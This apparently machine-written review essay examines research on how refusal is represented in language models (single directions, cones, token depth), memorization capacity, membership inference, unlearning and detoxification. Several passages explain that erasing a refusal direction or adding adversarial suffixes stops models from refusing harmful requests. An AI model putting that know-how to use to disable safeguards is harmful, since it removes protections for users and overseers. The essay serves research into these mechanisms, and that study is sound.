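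The inputs that succeeded had activations much like those of safe inputs. These activations did not point along the v directions, so ΔW had little effect on them, and the model performed the task as it would have before safety training.

This result was partly inevitable because the researchers analysed only successful attacks. A network's last activations determine its output, so an input that produces compliance must come to resemble a safe one at some point in the network. A more informative finding is that the activations moved steadily towards those of safe inputs as the researchers increased the amount of optimised material from one unit to ten.

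### What the researchers repeated on Llama

For a test on real models, Jain and colleagues wrote about 50 short instructions by hand and used GPT-4 to expand them to 500 safe and 500 unsafe ones. They compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, two open models from Meta. In both chat models, unlike in base Llama-2, the activations for safe and unsafe instructions formed separate groups.

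Most of the other measurements went no further than Llama-2, and several stayed in the toy:

| Measurement | Grammar model | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and unsafe activations separate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weight change is nearly orthogonal to the old weights | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| Fine-tuning shifts unsafe activations more than safe ones | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| Separation grows as α increases | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
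| Weight change responds mainly to unsafe inputs | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |
| One direction dominates the spread of unsafe inputs | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sensitivity falls for unsafe inputs | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |
| Successful adversarial inputs resemble safe ones | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |

Even the Llama-2 results are hard to interpret. Meta had not released a version with instruction tuning but no safety training, so the researchers had to calculate ΔW by subtracting the base model's weights from the chat model's. That difference includes everything Meta did after pretraining. The toy model's orthogonality result was meaningful because the researchers compared it with a baseline, but they report no such baseline for Llama-2.

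The grammar was built to capture how an operator and its operand combine to make an instruction safe or unsafe, but the instructions mostly lack this feature. Among the examples that Jain and colleagues print, "design" appears with both a safe and an unsafe operand, but most of the unsafe examples, such as "hijack airplanes" and "poison environment", are harmful from the verb alone. A model could separate the safe and unsafe examples without considering how operator and operand combine.

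### One direction in thirteen chat models

Better evidence came from a team that did not use a toy. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. The method subtracts the average activations for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones. This gives a direction r, which the researchers can erase from any activations x:

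x′ = x − r̂(r̂·x)

Here r̂ is r scaled to length 1. Erasing the direction made the models stop refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

Jain and colleagues cite the work of Arditi and colleagues as parallel, so the toy model did not predict its result. The two "single directions" also differ. The 62% figure describes variation among unsafe inputs, whereas Arditi and colleagues measured the difference between harmful and harmless inputs. Their evidence is also stronger, because they tested whether the direction causes refusals by erasing it, and refusals disappeared.

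Arditi and colleagues also found that adversarial suffixes, strings added to the end of a request, suppress the refusal direction as it passes through the network. This fits the toy model's explanation of why such inputs avoid refusal, but that explanation leaves out part of what happens in a real model. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, as *Minionese* (2026) recounts. Under some attacks, a model still represents a request as harmful but does not refuse it.

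Nothing in the toy model's pretraining marks an input as unsafe, and the model learns that distinction only when safety training introduces the null tokens. A large language model's pretraining text includes a great deal about bombs and poisons, and the model may already have learned to refuse before safety training. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, cite earlier work by Kissane and colleagues in which base models already refused substantially, which suggests that safety training amplifies something already present. Safety training may therefore create an entirely new direction, as it does in the toy model, only when the pretraining data contains no refusals.

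### Several directions, or a cone

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, challenged the idea that there is only one direction. Instead of subtracting averages, they searched for directions by optimisation. A good direction had to make the model answer harmful requests when they erased it, make it refuse harmless ones when they added it, and otherwise leave harmless answers alone. They then looked for sets of directions b₁ to b_N for which every combination

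r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N·b_N, with no λ below zero

also worked. Such a set of combinations forms a cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Within the Qwen family, larger models seemed to support cones with more dimensions.

Directions at right angles can still affect each other, because later layers mix them. When the team erased one direction, the activations pointed less strongly along another at right angles to it. They therefore searched for directions that stay unaffected in every layer when the others are erased. They found several, though each new one had a weaker effect than those before. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing four or more of these at once suppressed refusal better than erasing the usual single direction.

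A search can find directions that control refusal but that the model seldom uses. Wollschläger and colleagues checked one of their directions and found that changing a prompt's wording could suppress it, so ordinary text can at least affect it. They also acknowledge that they optimised every direction on the same target answers, which may have kept them from finding more distinct mechanisms.

A model may refuse because a request is dangerous, because the model has no body, or because the question is incomplete. Joad and colleagues computed a direction for each of 11 such categories of refusal in three chat models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

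Adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. At the strength used for the main comparison, Gemma refused at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse, but also at least 93% of those it should answer. Differences between directions are hard to see when a model refuses nearly everything, but the pattern was broadly similar at lower strengths. The manner of refusing did differ, with some directions producing moral objections and others producing statements that the model is not human or short expressions of confusion.

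Erasing a direction computed from a single category, however, removed at most 14.1% of Gemma's refusals across the full set of categories. Erasing one computed from a mixture of all 11 removed 81.1%. In Llama-3-8B, the best single-category direction removed 39.1% and the mixture direction removed 69.5%.

The mixture is still one direction, so these results do not refute Arditi and colleagues. They suggest that one direction can control most refusals if researchers compute it from varied examples. Joad and colleagues found a likely reason using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few features that are easier to interpret. Some features were active in every kind of refusal, while many others were specific to one subject or style.

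### What the null token built in

The toy task did not require that richer structure. Every unsafe input required the same output, so by the end of the string the network did not need to track which kind of unsafe input it had received. It is unsurprising, then, that one direction came to dominate. Safe inputs required many different outputs and therefore a more varied representation.

The same applies to sensitivity, because if the right answer is "null" whatever the details, a well-trained model should react little to small changes in them. Jain and colleagues give essentially this explanation. The null token may also partly explain why the activations form separate groups, since inputs that lead to the same next token tend to have similar activations in a network's last layers. A useful control would be to train the toy model to give one fixed token for some arbitrary class of harmless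 inputs. If those inputs also formed a tight group, the grouping would have little to do with safety.

The null token does not fully explain the toy's results, because training could have taught the model to refuse by changing how it processed all inputs, but the weight change was selective. This is the toy's most substantial finding about mechanism, but nobody can check it properly on Llama-2 without the missing intermediate model. The toy's result for the number of directions agrees fairly well with the evidence on control, but the design made a different result unlikely.

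In one respect, more safety training seems to have opposite effects in the toy and in a real model. In the toy, the dominant direction became more dominant as safety training went on. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed supplied safe answers into Llama-3-8B's later fine-tuning, then extracted a new refusal direction. Erasing that direction left most refusals in place, so the model no longer relied on it. The conflict is not exact, because they measured causal dependence and the toy result concerns the spread of activations. Even so, stronger safeguards are not necessarily more concentrated.

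### How many tokens deep is a refusal?

In the toy, safety training asks for a null token at every position in an unsafe answer. Real safety data usually contains complete refusals too, but most of what models learn from it concerns the opening words. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared safety-trained Llama and Gemma models with their base versions at each position in an answer. Its measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

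D = Σ p·log(p/q)

where p and q are the two models' probabilities for each possible next token. For a simplified case with only two options, refusing and not refusing, suppose the trained model refuses with probability 0.9 and the base model with probability 0.1. D is then about 1.76. If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4, it is only 0.02.

In both model families, the divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Even a base model became less likely to produce harmful text when the researchers wrote the start of a refusal into its answer. Safety training might therefore change later tokens less because a model can score well by learning to begin with "I cannot" and then continuing as it would have after pretraining alone. In the two-state Markov chain, this corresponds to training that blocks entry into unsafe text but does little to help the model leave it.

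Kao and colleagues tried to calculate how deep safety training ought to go. They use "safety depth" for the position in an answer at which the model refuses, and they represent each such position as a refusal state in a Markov chain. To keep the probability of leaving a refusal state below a small number δ, their theorem asks for a number of training steps T with

T > log(δ(1 − γ)) / log γ − 1

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly successive updates shrink. The 65 steps in their smallest example follow from δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9. The formula contains neither the length of an answer nor any position within it, so it limits training time and not depth in tokens.

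Safety depth also depends on a second condition, a minimum learning rate for each refusal state. In one example, the rate must be above 0.06 for state 1 and above 0.08 for state 2. At 0.075, only state 1 meets the condition, so Kao and colleagues put the largest safety depth at 1. At 0.09, both states meet it, and the largest depth rises to 2.

The minimum rates come from the starting probabilities, and the numbering of states 1 and 2 is arbitrary. Swapping the numbers changes the largest safety depth at a rate of 0.075 to 2 without changing the chain. The result would then also cover the new state 1, which fails the condition. A developer therefore cannot use the theory to decide how many tokens deep to train. The theory also assumes that a model never produces harmful text after a refusal, which is much of what a developer would want to establish.

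The experiments that accompany the theory suggest that depth helps. In the Gemma 2B test, deeper refusals did better than refusals at the start in all 11 categories of harm, but only by 0.01 to 0.10. Kao and colleagues also found that a combination of three models with shallow training scored higher than one Qwen model with deep training, so depth is not the only way to strengthen a safeguard.

Reasoning models complicate the idea of counting tokens from the start of an answer, because they write a long chain of thought first. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a trained probe to estimate, at each token, how strongly a model's activations pointed towards refusal. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the estimate dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer began, so the failure occurs before the answer's first token. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop, and in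 some of them the estimate rose.

Diffusion language models start with a masked or noisy answer and refine many positions together over a series of steps, instead of writing from left to right. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) tracked refusal words during this process in LLaDA-8B-Instruct. A refusal word became the leading candidate at some point in 100% of the answers that ended up safe and 98% of those that ended up unsafe, but in the safe answers it stayed in the lead for many more consecutive steps before the model settled on a token.

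## Do memorization laws measured on random strings and invented facts hold for real text?

Toy models of refusal mostly predict the direction and mechanism of an effect, while research on memorization also tries to predict its size. By training models on random strings or invented biographies, researchers have estimated how many bits a language model can store per parameter, and used these estimates to predict how models trained on web text will behave. This matters for safety because a model can repeat private details from its training data, and because developers sometimes want a model to forget something. The predictions have been fairly accurate for totals and averages, but poor for individual passages.

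### Measuring storage with random strings

A model that correctly completes "The capital of France is" may have stored one particular sentence, or it may have learned the fact from thousands of different ones. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, avoided this ambiguity by training small transformers on random strings of 64 tokens, each drawn independently from a vocabulary of 2,048. The tokens don't help predict one another, so a model can beat chance only on strings it has stored.

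Specifying one of 2,048 equally likely tokens takes log₂ 2048 = 11 bits, so each string carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If a trained model gives a string x the probability p(x), a compression program can use the model to encode x in −log₂ p(x) bits. The saving is the amount the model has memorized:

m(x) = 704 + log₂ p(x)

For example, if the model gives a string a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the string takes 100 bits to encode, so the model has memorized 604 of its 704 bits. The model's total memorization is the sum of the bits memorized over all the training strings.

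Morris and colleagues trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on datasets of increasing size. The total amount memorized rose with dataset size until it reached a ceiling roughly proportional to the number of parameters, at 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing parameters in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Because training does not always find the best possible weights, they treat their figures as lower bounds on capacity.

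### Why biographies give a lower figure

Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li had found a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter a year earlier. Their data described up to 20 million invented people in ordinary English sentences. Each person had a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and the employer determined the city where the person worked. Leaving out names, these details amount to about 47.6 bits per person. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters could store nearly four million such people.

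Part of the gap comes from what the two teams counted. Allen-Zhu and Li measured the model's loss only on names and attribute values, such as "Princeton, NJ", while Morris and colleagues counted every token. Allen-Zhu and Li's measurement therefore leaves out any capacity the model used to learn phrases like "received mentorship and guidance from faculty members".

The length of training also differed. Allen-Zhu and Li presented each fact 1,000 times, usually in different wordings, and with only 100 presentations their estimate fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps with 2,048 strings per step. About 36,000 random strings are enough to fill their 6.9-million-parameter model, so a run of that length presents each one more than 50,000 times. Morris and colleagues note the gap between the two estimates but do not test its causes.

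Other text in the training data may also reduce how many useful facts a model stores. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed in seven tokens of junk for every useful one, the capacity for facts presented 100 times fell by a factor of 20. When they also put a special token at the start of each useful passage, capacity fell by only a factor of two. Real web text contains a lot of junk, so neither 2 nor 3.6 bits per parameter is a safe estimate of how much useful knowledge a commercial model stores.

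Some researchers nevertheless use the figures to reason about such models. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Bojie Li cites both as a theoretical link between a model's size and its factual knowledge, and estimates the size of closed models from the facts they can recall. He gives the range as 2 to 4 bits, so any estimate that relies on the constant alone is uncertain by a factor of two, before other sources of error.

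### How far the constant depends on the set-up

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, applied the random-string method to adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained while the original model stays unchanged. When they trained all the weights of a model with 2.2 million parameters, they measured 3.95 bits per parameter, close to Morris and colleagues' result at 32-bit precision. Adapters on the same model stored less, between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, which widened the range of measured capacities.

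An adapter's capacity depended on its placement and training length as well as its size. An adapter of about 38,000 parameters stored 3.06 bits per parameter when applied to the layers that process each token position separately. One of almost the same size stored 2.03 when applied to the attention layers, which combine information from different positions. The figures were 14% to 34% lower after 16,000 training steps than after 256,000.

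An adapter on a frozen model with random weights stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, compared with 2.80 on a pretrained model. The low figure was mostly due to the random model's output layer, which was scaled so low that the model could never give any token a probability above about 2%. When Tan and colleagues added a single trainable number to rescale the outputs, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter, slightly more than on the pretrained model with the same addition. The adapter therefore didn't need the pretrained model's knowledge of language to store information.

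In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) estimated an even lower constant, 0.785 bits per parameter. They trained small two-layer transformers on short equations with random answers and counted only the bits in the answers.

| Source | Set-up | What counts as stored | Bits per trainable parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | All weights, random strings | Every token | 3.95 |
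| Morris and colleagues | All weights, random strings, 32-bit | Every token | 3.83 |
| Morris and colleagues | All weights, random strings, 16-bit | Every token | 3.51 |
| Tan and colleagues | Adapters, random strings | Every token | 2.0–3.4 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 1,000 presentations | Names and attribute values | About 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 100 presentations | Names and attribute values | About 1 |
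| Song and Ye | Equations with random answers | Answers only | 0.785 |

Two teams got similar results for full training on random strings, so 3.5 to 4 bits looks reproducible for that set-up. The other rows show how quickly the figure changes outside it.

Capacity is also only an upper limit, and how much of it a model uses depends on the training method. Tan and colleagues planted two-digit secrets in the answers of a training set. Models trained with SFT stored 92% of the secrets' bits. Those trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, stored none, because they rarely or never guessed a secret and so had no reward to learn from.

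### Separating memorization from learning in real text

In real text, a model can predict a sentence well without having stored it. To allow for this, Morris and colleagues compare the model with a reference model, typically a larger one trained on far more data. If the reference gives a passage the probability r(x), the bits specific to the trained model are

m(x) = log₂ (max(p(x), r(x)) / r(x))

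Suppose encoding a 64-token passage takes 200 bits with the reference and 150 with the trained model. The trained model has then memorized 50 bits beyond what general knowledge of the language explains. If the trained model needs 200 bits or more, measured memorization is zero.

The result depends on the choice of reference model. In these experiments, the reference model had trained on a larger dataset that included the trained model's data. Any of that data it had memorized would count as general knowledge, so the measured memorization would be too low.

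Morris and colleagues trained models on carefully deduplicated web text. Memorization first rose with dataset size and then fell. The models' predictions on new text got worse as the information in the data approached the capacity measured with random strings, and improved rapidly once the data exceeded it. That capacity therefore predicted roughly when models trained on real text switch from storing examples to learning general patterns. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model with no room left for individual examples has to rely on what they have in common.

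However, models do not seem to need to fill their memory before they generalize. Song and Ye trained small transformers on modular division, which follows a rule. Many of the models had ample room to memorize the training examples, yet the smaller of these solved new problems as soon as they had fitted the training data. Song and Ye compared training times and found that these models learned the rule faster than they could memorize an equally large set of random answers. Whether a model generalizes can therefore depend as much on how fast it learns the rule as on how much it can memorize.

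### A law for detecting training data

A membership inference attack is a method for guessing whether a passage was in a model's training data. The simplest version measures the model's loss on the passage and guesses "yes" if the loss is below a cut-off. Morris and colleagues scored this attack by its F1, which combines the share of "yes" guesses that are right with the share of training passages the attack finds. In their tests, random guessing scores 0.5.

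They fitted a curve to results from their small models:

F1 = ½(1 + c₁σ(c₂(C/D + c₃)))

Here C is the model's capacity in bits, D is the size of the dataset, σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, and the three constants c come from the fit. The curve should start near 1 for small datasets and fall towards 0.5 as D grows. The constants printed in the paper would make it rise instead, so they probably contain a misprint.

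To test the law, the researchers chose three target scores, calculated the dataset size that should produce each one, and trained two larger models on datasets of those sizes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the chosen sizes leave the same amount of capacity per passage in both models:

| Capacity per 64-token passage | Predicted F1 | Observed, 1.5 billion parameters | Observed, 124 million parameters |
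|---|---|---|---|
| About 33 bits | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| About 73 bits | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| About 297 bits | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Morris and colleagues describe the predictions as generally within 1.5 points of the observed scores, but only two of the six are. The largest errors, about 4 and 9 points, occur at the middle target, where the curve is steepest. But the predicted scores are in the right order for both models and fit the larger model better, so these results show no sign that the law becomes less accurate with scale.

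Commercial models typically train on at least 100 tokens per parameter, which leaves less than 2.5 bits of capacity per 64-token passage. At that capacity, the law predicts an F1 of 0.5 for an attack based on loss, meaning the attack should fail for the average passage.

### What a tiny average leaves room for

A model at the scale of Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters and is trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Spread evenly over the training text, this would be about 0.002 bits per token. A 1,000-token article would get about 2 bits, far too little to reproduce it.

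Training does not spread memory evenly across the text, so the model could recall a great deal of it completely even if it stores little per token on average. For example, if storing prose word for word takes 3 bits per token beyond what general knowledge of the language supplies, 1% of the model's capacity would hold 96 million tokens. That is enough for several hundred novels, but less than 0.001% of the training text.

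Repetition has a large effect on which passages a model stores. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on web text with inserted biographies, book passages and test questions. The researchers decided at random which items to insert and how often, so differences between the items could not explain the results. The table gives the loss attack's scores on the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. Each score is the probability that the attack ranks a randomly chosen inserted passage above a randomly chosen one that the researchers left out.

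| Copies in the training data | Biographies | Passages from little-read books |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All inserted passages together | 0.69 | 0.63 |

For passages seen once, the result is close to 0.5, the chance level that the law of Morris and colleagues predicts for a model of this kind. The attack is almost perfect for passages seen 64 times. An auditor who looked only at the last row would miss this difference. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) cites a similar 2026 result by Maricato, in which overall membership scores hid leakage concentrated in individual records.

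Wei and colleagues also recovered private details from the models. An attacker who knew most of a biography could infer the missing details from the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens with nearly 100% accuracy once the training data contained 16 copies. Accuracy fell sharply if the attacker knew only the person's name. On almost every test, the same number of copies left weaker traces when the corpus had 500 billion tokens than when it had 100 billion, which agrees in direction with the membership law and Allen-Zhu and Li's junk experiment.

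One of Allen-Zhu and Li's findings about mechanism also partly carried over. In their toy data, a model that saw each biography in only one wording could recite it but could hardly use the facts elsewhere, while varied wording made the facts retrievable. When Wei and colleagues trained models on many copies of each biography, attacks that used only a name worked better on the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases than on the model trained on exact copies. Paraphrasing test questions did not help, however, and the model still failed on the original questions.

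Verbatim output can mislead, because a model may complete a passage that was never in its training data. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, found 1,000 sequences that a model with 1.5 billion parameters could complete word for word. After they removed every exact copy of these sequences from the training data and retrained the model from scratch, it still completed 74.4% of them. Many of the sequences such a search finds are software licences and other boilerplate, which a model can learn from near-copies. In Morris and colleagues' experiments on deduplicated data, the completion rate for training text fell as the training set grew, until it matched the rate for text the model had never seen.

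### Which passages will a larger model memorize?

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a planned model will memorize a particular set of medical records. The capacity figures can't show this, so the natural approach is to train a small model on the same data and check what it memorizes. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) tested that approach with Pythia, a family of models trained on the same text in the same order. The paper counted a sequence as memorized if the model, given 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly.

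They then compared each smaller model with the one of 12 billion parameters:

| Smaller model | Share of its memorized sequences that the 12B model also memorized | Share of the 12B model's memorized sequences that it had caught |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 95.6% | 19.7% |
| 410 million | 94.0% | 40.1% |
| 1.4 billion | 92.6% | 55.4% |
| 6.9 billion | 88.4% | 79.5% |

If a small model memorizes a record, the large one very probably will too, but a small model's failure to memorize a record is only weak evidence that the large one won't. Even the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which takes more than half as much compute to train as the largest one, failed to memorize a fifth of what the largest memorized. These misses are the more serious errors for someone trying to protect private data.

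Testing the large model early in its own training run worked no better. About a sixth of the way through the run, the 12-billion-parameter model had memorized only half of the early sequences that it would have memorized by the end. Total memorization can therefore grow smoothly with model size even though it remains hard to predict whether a model will memorize a particular passage.

Prediction seems easier in fine-tuning. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) trained a classifier on records of which sequences a model memorized in one fine-tuning run. The classifier predicted memorization in new runs on unseen data, including runs with other subjects, model families and model sizes. Removing the sequences with the highest predicted risk substantially reduced memorization with almost no loss of performance. An experiment that takes little compute can thus give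 useful warnings about fine-tuning data, although such experiments failed to do so for pretraining.

### Fine-tuning as a stand-in for pretraining

Many privacy experiments use fine-tuning even when the question is about pretraining. Researchers train a finished model several times over on a small set of private or invented records and measure what leaks. König and colleagues treat this as a threat to construct validity. They argue that it overstates the leakage of data a model sees once in pretraining, because repeated passes strengthen memorization, while a model usually forgets examples from early in a single long pass. They warn that developers who rely on such results may sacrifice performance for protection they do not need.

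The evidence from attacks supports this. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that attacks work much better on fine-tuned models than on large pretrained ones, where they often fail. It adds that apparent successes on pretrained models often come from a difference between the two sets of test passages, such as their date. In experiments for *SOFT* (2025), a defence against these attacks, some attacks on fully fine-tuned Pythia models scored as high as 0.9, measured on the same scale as the Hubble results.

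The *SOFT* experiments found significant leakage after a single pass, so repetition does not fully explain it. Fine-tuning data also comes last, so no later training overwrites it. Wei and colleagues tested timing by confining the inserted passages to one quarter of pretraining. The finished model had no measurable memory of passages from the first quarter, but it leaked passages from the last quarter more than passages spread over the whole run. Biderman and colleagues cite an earlier finding that position in the training order made no difference in Pythia. The results may conflict because widely copied web text recurs throughout training, whereas the Hubble passages stopped appearing.

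Panda and colleagues added "canaries", unusual tokens that make leakage easier to detect, to conversations in a fine-tuning set. Rare tokens leaked most, followed by tokens to which the model assigned low probability and then by random ones. Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the experiment in pretraining and found the same order, but only the rare tokens leaked noticeably after one or four repetitions, while the other kinds needed 16. The loss attack detected no leakage from ordinary conversations seen once. The fine-tuning results therefore predicted which canaries are most vulnerable in pretraining, but they were a poor guide to how much ordinary text leaks.

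### Unlearning invented authors

The same doubt applies to TOFU, a widely used test of unlearning that Maini and colleagues introduced in 2024. Researchers fine-tune a model on facts about invented authors, apply an unlearning method to some of those authors, and check whether the model has forgotten them and kept the rest. Because the authors do not exist, the model can have learned about them only from this short, recent training run. This gives the test a known answer, but a method might score well by partly undoing the run, which is not possible for facts that a model learned in the middle of pretraining. A good score also does not show whether the method removed the knowledge or only hid it.

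Wei and colleagues built a test on pretraining data instead. They took the passages and biographies that their largest model had seen 256 times, chose half as targets for unlearning, and required the model to retain the other half. They tried three unlearning methods, each with many settings. An ideal method would make the model match one that had never seen the targets, while leaving everything else intact.

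None of the three methods succeeded. All of them weakened the model's memory of the targets, but they also damaged its memory of similar passages it was supposed to keep. The experiment does not compare these results with TOFU scores for the same methods, so it cannot show how misleading tests on invented authors are. It does show that the three methods are imprecise at removing knowledge from pretraining, even when researchers know exactly which texts to remove and how often they appeared in its training data.

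## Can an experiment with Markov chains show which pretraining data make a model easier to detoxify?

Because unlearning removes pretraining knowledge imprecisely, developers often try to keep harmful text out of the pretraining data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes filters for sexual content and sensitive personal details, alongside later safety training. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) recommends nearly the opposite for toxic language, such as slurs and abuse. It argues that a model pretrained on more toxic text is easier to detoxify afterwards. The argument starts from a tiny transformer trained on three Markov chains.

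The advice contradicts common practice, so checking even the direction of the effect is a meaningful test of the toy model. In language models with a billion parameters, the effect was in the predicted direction, but that experiment did not measure the cause suggested by the toy model.

### Twelve features in four dimensions

Many researchers assume that a network represents a concept, or feature, as a direction in its activation space. A four-dimensional space has room for only four directions at right angles to one another. If a network represents more features than its activation space has dimensions, some of their directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition.

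Li and colleagues suspected that filtering increases the overlap between toxicity and other features. If toxic text is rare, the network may represent toxicity in nearly the same direction as some unrelated but more common feature. Suppose the cosine between the two directions is 0.8. Pushing the activations 10 units away from toxicity then also moves them 8 units away from the other feature, which may damage the model's ordinary abilities.

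Li and colleagues used three cyclic Markov chains that share four symbols but have different transition tables. A chain that runs A → B → C → D → A, for example, yields four sequences, one for each starting symbol. They treat each sequence as a feature, so the three chains have 12 features in total. They trained a four-layer transformer on these sequences. Its residual stream, the list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to, had only four dimensions.

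They measured overlap with a quantity they call entanglement. If vᵢ is the direction of feature i, scaled to length 1, then

Eᵢ = the largest value of |vᵢ·vⱼ| over all other features j

Features that point in opposite directions also count as entangled, because pushing on one still moves the other.

Geometry sets a minimum for the most entangled feature. Take N directions in M dimensions and write all their cosines in an N × N table. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the table's eigenvalues add up to N, and at most M of them differ from zero. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are equal, at N/M each, which gives a total of at least N²/M. That total also equals the sum of the squares of all the entries in the table. Taking away the N ones on the diagonal leaves

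Σ (vᵢ·vⱼ)² ≥ N²/M − N, summed over all i ≠ j

There are N(N − 1) such entries, so their average is at least (N − M) / ((N − 1)M). The largest can't be below the average, and therefore

max Eᵢ ≥ √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M))

This is the Welch bound. With 12 features in four dimensions, the sum is at least 144/4 − 12 = 24, so the average is at least 24/132, or 0.18, and the bound is the square root of that, 0.43. Li and colleagues describe 0.43 as the minimum *average* entanglement, but the derivation shows only that the largest value is at least 0.43.

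Li and colleagues trained 10 networks on each dataset, and the features from the two well-represented chains had an entanglement of about 0.8, far above the lowest possible value. Four dimensions can hold 12 directions with no cosine above 0.5 (for example, all directions with two coordinates of equal size and two zeros), so lack of space explains only part of the overlap. The rest must come from how the network learned or how the researchers estimated the directions.

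The third chain supplied less data than the other two, and its share varied across datasets. When the chain was very rare, its features were more entangled than the others. As its share rose, their entanglement dropped sharply toward the average for the other features.

Li and colleagues compare the rare chain to toxic text in a filtered corpus. By this analogy, more toxic text should give toxicity a more distinct direction, which a developer could suppress with less harm to the model's other behavior. The claim about suppression is an inference, because they never tried to suppress the rare chain in the toy. The toy also gives no sign that too much toxic text could be a problem.

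### Adding 4chan to the training data

For the larger test, Li and colleagues trained Olmo-1B, an open model design with about a billion parameters, from scratch. The clean text came from C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and the toxic text came from 4chan, a forum known for its unrestricted and often abusive discussion. They kept the amount of clean text constant and added enough 4chan text to make up 0% to 25% of the data, in steps of five percentage points. The total ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained on each mix twice, with different random seeds.

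The researchers then used linear probes to look for toxicity inside the models. ToxiGen, a dataset of statements about minority groups, supplied 8,960 texts that people had labelled as toxic or not. The researchers trained a separate probe on each attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher for a model trained on data with 25% 4chan text than for one trained on data with none. The model trained with 4chan text also had more heads whose probes were highly accurate, which matters because the next experiment intervened only on the heads with the most accurate probes.

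That experiment used activation steering, which pushes a model's activations in a chosen direction while it generates text. Li and colleagues steered 30 attention heads away from toxicity at three strengths. They also tried a prompt asking for respectful answers, SFT on general instruction data, and DPO on general preference data. The models continued 3,000 prompts from each of two datasets, and an automatic rater scored the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues also measured loss on ordinary web text to see how much each treatment damaged the model's language ability.

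| Treatment after pretraining | ToxiGen, 0% 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, 0% | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% | Loss, 0% | Loss, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
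| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the model trained partly on 4chan text was more toxic on both datasets than the model trained on clean text alone. After every treatment, it was less toxic. With steering, toxicity was lowest when the share of 4chan text was 10%. It rose at higher shares but stayed below the level of the clean model. With either SFT or DPO, toxicity was lowest at 10% or 15%, depending on the dataset.

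The DPO row is the most relevant to safety training. DPO lowered ToxiGen toxicity by 2.5 points in the clean model and by 22 points in the model with 10% 4chan text, at almost the same loss. With SFT, the two models finished less than two points apart on ToxiGen, which is hard to distinguish from noise with two training runs per mix.

Before any treatment, 4chan text did little harm to general ability. The mean score on eight benchmarks stayed at 0.51 or 0.52 for every mix. Among models trained on the same total number of tokens, accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test rose from 31.2% with no 4chan text to 32.8% with 20%, then fell to 31.4% with 25%. Guessing gives about 25% on MMLU, so these models are too weak to show much about harm to advanced abilities.

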